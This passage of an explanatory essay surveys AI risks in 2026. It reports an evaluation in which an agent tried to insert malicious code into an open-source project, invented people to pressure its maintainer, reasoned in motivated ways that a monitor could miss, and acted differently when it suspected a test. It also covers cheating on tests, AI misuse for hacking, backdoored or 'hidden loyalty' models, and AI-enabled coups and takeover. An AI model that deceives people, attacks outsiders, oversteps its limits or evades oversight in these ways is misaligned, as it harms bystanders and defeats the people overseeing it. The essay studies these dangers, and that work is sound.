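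In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the test within an hour of noticing the behaviour, which had begun three days earlier. It found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases the attempts had failed only because people were vigilant.

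The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left internet access on and disabled the filters. AISI had also written some of the instructions badly, which led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

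A more sympathetic explanation is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for part of the exercise, as it wrote at the time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every trial. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

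The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, and its errors all favored that conclusion. For example, it found a file meant for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It makes supervision harder, because someone reading the model's reasoning would find an apparently innocent explanation for the attack.

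They then put eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (%) | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
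| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable version with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 usually gave a better reason, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, and they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's score may be too high, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and so may not have believed there was a victim.

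### What AI has added to misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company looked at speed, scale and depth to try to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm people did with AI than they would have without it.

A Russian state-linked espionage group automated much of its phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) reports that AI did the research, registered web addresses, set up the computers that sent the messages and watched for victims. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries and embassies, though some were organisations the group had only planned to attack. In several of the report's cases, AI agents carried out the break-in and the theft, while people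 mostly chose the targets and looked through what had been stolen. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces.

CyberScoop (2026) summarises the report as showing that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. That claim is probably too strong. The best evidence for it is a workshop for attack tools run by Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Properly measuring how much Claude helped would also require knowing how the same people would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

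Another Anthropic study looked at 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. Attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. All 13,873 actions Anthropic recorded fitted into a standard catalogue of attack methods. This suggests that AI has so far made known methods faster and easier to combine, without adding many new ones. But Anthropic says the catalogue has no entry for what distinguishes the most dangerous groups, such as letting AI direct an entire attack.

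Only one case in the September report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may be working, or attackers may not have tried using them yet.

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. The Pioneer mentions that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to such weapons, but a blocked request doesn't show that the person could have made anything. In 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio and others tested AI models and virologists on practical laboratory problems, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. In a trial by the research group Active Site, published in early 2026, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to making viruses, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core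 tasks, against about 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

So models may supply more knowledge than most experts have, while beginners still lack practical laboratory skills. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out that models from late 2026 would teach beginners better. It also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who might lack only the knowledge a model supplies.

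### From minimal damage to hundreds of billions

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could exist within 6 to 12 months. He feared it might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table compares this scenario with what happened in July.

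| | The July incident | Amodei's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 700 agents on OpenAI's computers | Hijacked computers across the internet |
| Duration | Days | Persistent, despite attempts to remove it |
| Defences overcome | Two outside companies and part of OpenAI's network | Those of most organisations |
| Damage | Minimal | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Sceptics can point out that everything in the last column is a guess, and that ordinary precautions worked quite well. One careful maintainer defeated the attack on the open-source project. AISI says the most effective response is still "standard cyber hygiene", meaning basic computer security done properly. OpenAI and AISI have since tightened their sandboxes and monitoring.

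Liability, which Sacks prefers, might handle some of the rest. OpenAI is a known company with plenty of money, so a victim can sue it, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to isolate its agents better. But damage on the scale Amodei describes would be a large fraction of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and a smaller developer or a stranger running an open-weight model couldn't pay for it at all.

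The usual answer to the sceptics is that capability is rising quickly. In April, Anthropic revealed that a Mythos model had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In May, AISI found that Mythos was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. In AISI's 100 scenarios, three successive OpenAI models attempted an attack in 0%, 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain the increase.

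OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If open-weight models trail by six to ten months on difficult work, they would reach those abilities between January and May 2027. Better sandboxes at OpenAI would then not protect anyone from agents run by others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

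Capability alone wouldn't be enough to turn events like July's into the botnet in Amodei's scenario, though. The scenario also assumes that the agents' conduct doesn't improve, but Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often in AISI's test scenarios, for reasons that remain unclear. The agents would also have to keep the botnet running while the owners of the hijacked computers, their suppliers and several governments all tried to remove it, which no agent has shown it can do.

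The incidents are therefore strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes attack people nobody asked them to attack, and that a well-funded company can fail to notice for days. They offer little support for any particular figure or date. The small amount of damage shouldn't reassure sceptics much either, since the agents in July were looking for a way to cheat on a test rather than trying to cause damage, and the harm they did depended on which actions seemed useful for cheating.

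### How much the public can find out

Most of what anyone outside OpenAI knows about the July incident comes from OpenAI or from people it gave access to. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions to examine, which did not include whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR couldn't run the main model.

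METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, to review the transcripts. It admits that these models were often unreliable and that, while drafting and editing, it had in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, which are embarrassing enough for OpenAI that a whitewash seems unlikely. The gaps in what METR could examine are a more serious problem than bias in its report.

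Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had overlooked some transcripts. The company found a fourth incident, from January, only while gathering material for METR in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

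Relying on companies' own reports could distort the record in either direction. A company may hide an accident or, as some critics suspect, exaggerate it as advertising. Exaggeration is fairly unlikely in the case of the attack on Hugging Face, since Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI did. AISI is a government body and reported a failure of its own. The record on misuse has less independent confirmation, because usually only the developer can see what its users ask for, and nobody else sees what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

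On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Another commenter on LessWrong wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to an airline when it investigates an American plane crash. The airline can't exclude any days of a flight's history from that investigation. The commenter thought legislators should consider compelling similar access after serious AI incidents.

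## How control of AI could become political control

People who worry about concentrated power fear AI that does exactly what a few people ask more than AI that does things nobody asked for, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Why rulers need other people

A government can do very little unless many people carry out its orders. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to collect taxes and pay salaries, and workers have to produce something to tax. Any of them can refuse, which limits a ruler even where the law doesn't. Company owners face a similar limit, since employees can strike, resign or report a crime.

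In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Most of the army stood aside. But senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money and millions of workers went on strike, so he gave up within a week. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he hadn't obeyed. The legislators voted within hours to end martial law.

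A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With ten participants, it is about 90%. If AI could do the work of the other 990, the plot would be far safer for the plotters.

The calculation exaggerates how much protection large numbers provide, because it treats each person's choice as independent. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Another political scientist, Naunihal Singh, argues that officers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. A few plotters who seem likely to win can therefore bring along thousands of people who never supported them.

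### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. The report is about AI that could replace people in most government and military work, which no current model can do.

People who already hold office could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems and tell the supplier to make the systems obey the head of state personally. Each replacement could have an ordinary justification, such as lower costs or fewer casualties. If the leader later ordered the systems to arrest the opposition or ignore a court, nobody would be left in the chain of command to refuse.

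AI doesn't have to remove this check, because a developer could train a model to refuse unlawful orders. A leader couldn't get around its refusals by promoting more compliant copies, since all the copies would behave alike. But the same uniformity would make an obedient model more dangerous than a human army, in which somebody nearly always objects. The danger therefore depends largely on who decides what the model does when an order conflicts with the law.

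A senior employee at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty by secretly altering its training. The model could then behave normally in tests but serve that employee once it controlled something important, such as a fleet of military drones. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the employee might need to interfere only once.

Researchers have built simple versions of this. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. A year later Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth,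 which could only query the model as a customer would, failed.

Both experiments planted fairly narrow behaviour. Lasting loyalty to one person, in situations the plotter hadn't foreseen, would probably be harder to train and easier to notice. But buyers' tests may still miss it. The US Defense Department evaluates the Claude models it buys by giving them prompts that mimic real work and checking their responses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This method is closer to what the unsuccessful team did.

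Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. They might be a company's leaders, the officials in charge of a secret government project, or both. They could use the AI to break into opponents' computers, design weapons, plan strategy or win over the public, gaining power until they could seize control. People comparing released models would get no warning of this, because those comparisons leave out models that a company holds back, as OpenAI did with Astra.

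| Route | Who is best placed to use it | What they need first | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | A head of state or military commander | Authority to replace people with AI | Models that refuse unlawful orders |
| Hidden loyalties | A senior person at an AI developer | Secret control over training | Outsiders who can inspect the model and its training data |
| Exclusive access | A developer's leaders, or officials working with them | A large lead in capability | Rivals or public bodies with equally good models |

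### How a company could become indispensable

Hadshar has made a broader version of the argument for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Its article *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. According to Hadshar's summary, *New 80k problem profile*, automation could change this by making human labour less valuable, giving small groups large AI workforces, and possibly putting one developer far ahead of the others.

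Suppose a developer automates its own research and within a year has much better models than its rivals. It runs millions of copies of them. Businesses and government agencies replace most of their staff with these copies because the copies are cheaper and make fewer mistakes. People who lose their jobs can no longer strike. After a few years, the tax office, the electoral roll and much of the army's planning run on one company's models.

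A president who expects to lose an election then asks the company to help remove opposition voters from the rolls. The company agrees in return for a promise that nobody will regulate it. A court orders the government to restore the voters, but the agencies that would carry out the order also use the company's models, and the few remaining officials owe their jobs to the president. This scenario doesn't require robot soldiers, and everything before the president's request would have looked like ordinary business.

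The economic part is the easiest to quantify. If a company starts with 1% of the world's output and doubles every year while everyone else grows by 3%, it will have 22% after five years and just over half after seven. No company that large has ever grown so fast for so long. Anthropic's sales grew rapidly in 2026, but in August they still equaled only about 0.05% of world output.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes how AI surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons could help someone seize power. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, listed the Chinese Communist Party as his first worry, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres and, finally, AI companies, though he admitted that this last was awkward for him to say. The companies have data centres, expertise and daily contact with enormous numbers of users. He thought they mainly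 lacked the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and he wanted close scrutiny of how they govern themselves.

The order of the list suits Anthropic, which supports export controls on China. But a company that only wanted its customers to see it as dangerous would gain little by suggesting that it might threaten democracy.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose political control without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, organisations that switch to it will outcompete those that don't. People could then lose their influence even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or any hostile AI.

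Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. It needs healthy, educated citizens with jobs, and a long general strike would ruin it. If AI later does most of the work and a few AI companies provide 80% of the revenue, the government could ignore a strike but not a threat by those companies to leave. These changes can reinforce each other, because the companies can spend their money on lobbying, and people who get their news and advice from AI may be slow to object.

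The nearest existing comparison is with countries that depend on oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed individual countries over a much longer period, found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. The comparison is only partial, though, because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and ministries.

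In a milder version of this outcome, a few people who own AI companies end up with most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a version in which competition makes even the owners hand over their decisions to AI, until no human controls the result. The usual division of AI risks would count this loss of control as an accident, even if every system had done what its owner wanted.

### Rival laboratories and slow adoption

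Competition between developers is the most obvious protection against a takeover by one company. Exclusive access to a model gives little advantage if three rivals have models that are nearly as good, as they did in May 2026. A government can also use one company's model to check another's for hidden loyalties. This protection would weaken if AI sped up its own development so much that the leading company got far ahead of its rivals, or if the government merged the leading projects into one.

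Competition between AI companies offers much less protection against a head of state who wants an obedient AI workforce, because only one supplier has to agree. It may even help the head of state, since a company has less reason to refuse a contract that a rival will probably take.

Another objection is that armies and ministries are cautious buyers and will adopt AI slowly. The Defense Department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret work. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that people still made the final decisions in that conflict. A coup of the kind Davidson and his co-authors describe therefore seems unlikely within the next year or two. But plotters would only need to replace the people whose refusal could stop them.

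*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. A financial crash, a war or a public backlash could halt that progress for years. This would give people time to respond, though they might not use it, because no single step towards disempowerment would look alarming.

A plotter would also need AI that reliably follows instructions, which current models don't do. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when told not to. A leader who gave such a model control of an army would remove the people who might refuse an order, but also those who might notice the model pursuing a different goal. An attempted coup could therefore turn into an accident on a much larger scale.

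A further obstacle is that a company has no army or police. A government can arrest its executives, take over its data centres or cut off its customers, but only while the government's forces can act without the company's AI. This suggests that company heads are less likely to seize power alone than with people in government, or after the government has come to depend on their models.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

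In 2026 the American government and Anthropic openly tested each other's power. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to direct lethal weapons by itself, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

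On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

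Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and several began to within hours. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two different laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising official policy, and that the law allowed neither the label nor the ban on all business with contractors. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, a senior official told Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

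An appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September, under the other law, so the department can keep removing Claude from its systems. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform military work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

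On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

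The department's fear resembles the worry about hidden loyalties. The department first claimed that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The department then argued that the company might "poison" a later version. Any developer could do that in principle, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The government had no specific evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage.

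*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also relied on occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. In California, the government cited one incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident looks more like a badly chosen product than disloyalty, but it shows how a developer's choices can limit what officials are able to do.

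| Source of power | Who had it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing certain uses | Anthropic | It kept its two limits, at the risk of losing the work |
| Changing supplier | Defense Department | OpenAI announced a deal within hours |
| Forcing a company to supply AI | Government | Hegseth threatened to do it, but the government backed off |
| Cutting a company off from its customers | Government | A federal judge found the order illegal |

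The government had more power than Anthropic. It could replace the company, which told the court that enforcing the orders in full could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue alone. But the government couldn't make Anthropic accept its terms, and it still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The courts also restrained the government, at least for a time. A country without several AI companies of its own would have been in a much weaker position.

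The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The time needed to replace a supplier is a useful measure of its power. If replacing Claude had taken five years, or if no other company had a comparable model, Anthropic could have insisted on much more.

People can fairly disagree about whether Anthropic or the Pentagon was the danger. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a government do without informers and soldiers who might refuse orders, so Anthropic's refusal was roughly like the officials' refusal to work for Kapp. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

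But nobody elected Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That objection would be stronger if Anthropic had asked to approve individual operations. The department said it had, based on a meeting in which Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials could call them for an exception to the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond setting the limits.

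### Concentrated power in safety researchers' own lists

Some AI safety researchers worry about the power of those who own AI as well as about runaway machines, though critics sometimes suggest otherwise. In June 2023, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The paper treats concentrated power as a form of malicious use, alongside engineered pandemics. It also warns that a government trying to prevent misuse might keep AI in the hands of a trusted few and end up creating a lasting totalitarian regime.

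In 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that the company's aim was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", meaning a dictatorship based on AI that is generally as capable as people. He worried that Musk himself might end up with that kind of control. The email became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company's charter, published in 2018, committed it to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

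Today 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among its core problems, along with power-seeking AI systems and engineered pandemics. It lists gradual disempowerment among its emerging priorities.

The critics are right that concentrated power got less attention than accidents and misuse. The Statement on AI Risk didn't mention it, and 80,000 Hours didn't publish its profile of the problem, *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), until April 2025. The tests Amodei proposed in June 2026 wouldn't require anyone to check whether a model was secretly loyal to the people who built it.

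The two groups also mean somewhat different things by concentrated power. Stoller and the AI Now Institute object to power that large companies already have over customers, workers and legislators. Hendrycks and Davidson mostly fear a future group that could rule without needing anyone's consent. Someone can believe in either danger and not the other, though a company that already dominates its market would be better placed to attempt the kind of takeover Davidson describes.

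## Comparing the dangers

Calling concentrated power a greater danger than accidents or misuse could mean that it is more likely, that it would do more harm, that it would affect more people, that nobody could undo it, that it would fall on those least able to bear it, or that work against it would achieve more. A danger can rank first by one of these measures and last by another. For example, stairs kill more people than volcanoes in most years, but a single eruption can destroy a city.

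| | Wrong consequential decisions | Accidents and misuse | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Certain, since they already happen | Small cases have happened, but experts dispute the chance of a catastrophe | A few firms lead the market, but experts dispute the chance of a takeover |
| Worst case | Many individual lives ruined or lost | Human extinction | A dictatorship that nobody can remove |
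| Reversibility | Partial, often after years | None after extinction | Poor if rulers no longer need other people |
| Who suffers | Mostly people who are poor, ill or disabled | Potentially everyone | Everyone outside the ruling group |
| What action can do | Known legal remedies help when governments apply them | Uncertain, and partly dependent on unsolved research | Uncertain, but more before a takeover than after one |

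Concentrated power arguably ranks second in both likelihood and severity, so its overall rank depends heavily on how one combines the two. It also depends on how one defines an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which includes anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. By that definition, a permanent, repressive world regime belongs in the same category as extinction.

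### An expected-harm calculation

The usual way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose automated decisions wrongly cut off 100,000 people a year from their income, or a million in a decade. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe that kills 100 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening per decade. On average, that is 100,000 deaths a decade.

Comparing the two dangers requires deciding how many wrongful cut-offs are as bad as one death. If the number is 50, the catastrophe is equivalent to 5 million cut-offs per decade, compared with 1 million from wrongful decisions. If the catastrophe is also a hundred times less likely than assumed, it is equivalent to only 50,000, and the wrongful decisions do more harm. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how the result for the catastrophe changes with the two guesses, which are how many cut-offs equal one death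 and how likely the catastrophe is.

| Chance of the catastrophe per decade | One death counts as 10 cut-offs | One death counts as 50 cut-offs | One death counts as 1,000 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |

If 50 cut-offs count as much as one death, the two dangers are equally serious when the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 5,000 per decade. We can't tell from history whether the actual chance is higher or lower, because the catastrophe would probably not have happened yet at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

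The same calculation can be applied to concentrated power, with one more guess. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per decade that a small group uses AI to take over a country of 100 million people, and count each year that a person lives under its rule as one cut-off. If people remove the group after five years, the expected harm is 500,000. If it rules for 50 years, the expected harm is 5 million, the same as for the catastrophe. How long the group rules matters as much as how likely the takeover is, and AI that replaced soldiers and officials could make its rule last much longer.

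The calculation leaves out things that people reasonably care about. It treats a lost income as equally bad for everyone, although it is worse for a person with no savings. It also doesn't distinguish misfortune from injustice. A government that takes money from someone who owes nothing has violated that person's rights, and many people think it must stop, however large other dangers are.

It also stops at 100 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 80 times as many people and prevent all future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that, if those future lives count, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth an enormous amount. By that reasoning, extinction outweighs almost everything else, however unlikely it is. Some people accept this conclusion, and others take it as a reason to distrust the argument.

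Finally, the larger danger isn't necessarily the one where effort would do the most good. Suppose $10 million would let governments prevent a fifth of the wrongful cut-offs, or 200,000 over the decade. The same money spent on AI safety might reduce the chance of the catastrophe by a hundredth of its current level. With the original numbers, that would be equivalent to preventing 50,000 cut-offs. Spending the money on the smaller danger would then do four times as much good.

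### The AI Impacts surveys

Experts might be able to supply better numbers. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five worried the most people:

| Scenario | Researchers who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern (%) |
|---|---|
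| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86 |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79 |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73 |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73 |
| AI worsens inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately | 71 |

Researchers ranked misuse by dangerous groups and control by authoritarian rulers equally. But the question didn't separate how bad a scenario would be from how likely it was, so researchers may have ranked deepfakes first because deepfakes were sure to happen. The scenario about political power was also about rulers, not companies.

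The survey asked separately about extinction, and the answers depended on the wording. Participants asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Other participants, asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, gave a median answer of 10%. An outcome can't be less likely than one of the ways of reaching it, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

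Wording can matter far more than that. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question gave examples of other unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but applying the break-even point in the expected-harm example requires much finer judgement than these answers suggest people have.

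Critics also question who takes part. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. That rate is fairly normal for a survey of this size, and Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. In the 2024 survey, which Alexander cites in his reply to the critics, 72% of the 1,580 participants wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, compared with 70% the year before.

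The choice of experts affects the answer even more. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The second question was broader, but people who already expect a catastrophe are also more likely to work on preventing one, so the group's median partly reflects who chose the field.

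### Rankings that include centralised power

The most direct comparison comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, estimating the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

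| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with business as usual (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) | Chance with practical efforts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5 | 16.9–26.4 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 15.1–27.5 | 12 |
| Centralised power | 18.0 | 12.1–24.8 | 11 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 | 12.0–21.6 | 7 |

Centralised power ranks just behind two other risks: weapons and cyberattacks, which are forms of misuse, and dangerous capabilities, which could do harm through either misuse or accidents. The intervals overlap too much for the study to show clearly which danger is greatest. When the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included centralised power, which came second.

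Practical efforts would cut the estimated danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from centralised power by only about two-fifths. One expert called centralised power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are best placed to capture its benefits. However, the difference between centralised power and the two risks above it is too small to mean much.

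The study's definitions make its ranking less useful for the dispute about AI companies. Its category of centralised power also covers the unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert could have rated it highly while thinking mainly of inequality. The study also counted very different events as catastrophes, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm like global democratic collapse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the table understates the importance of centralised power, because it counts only whether an event passes the threshold.

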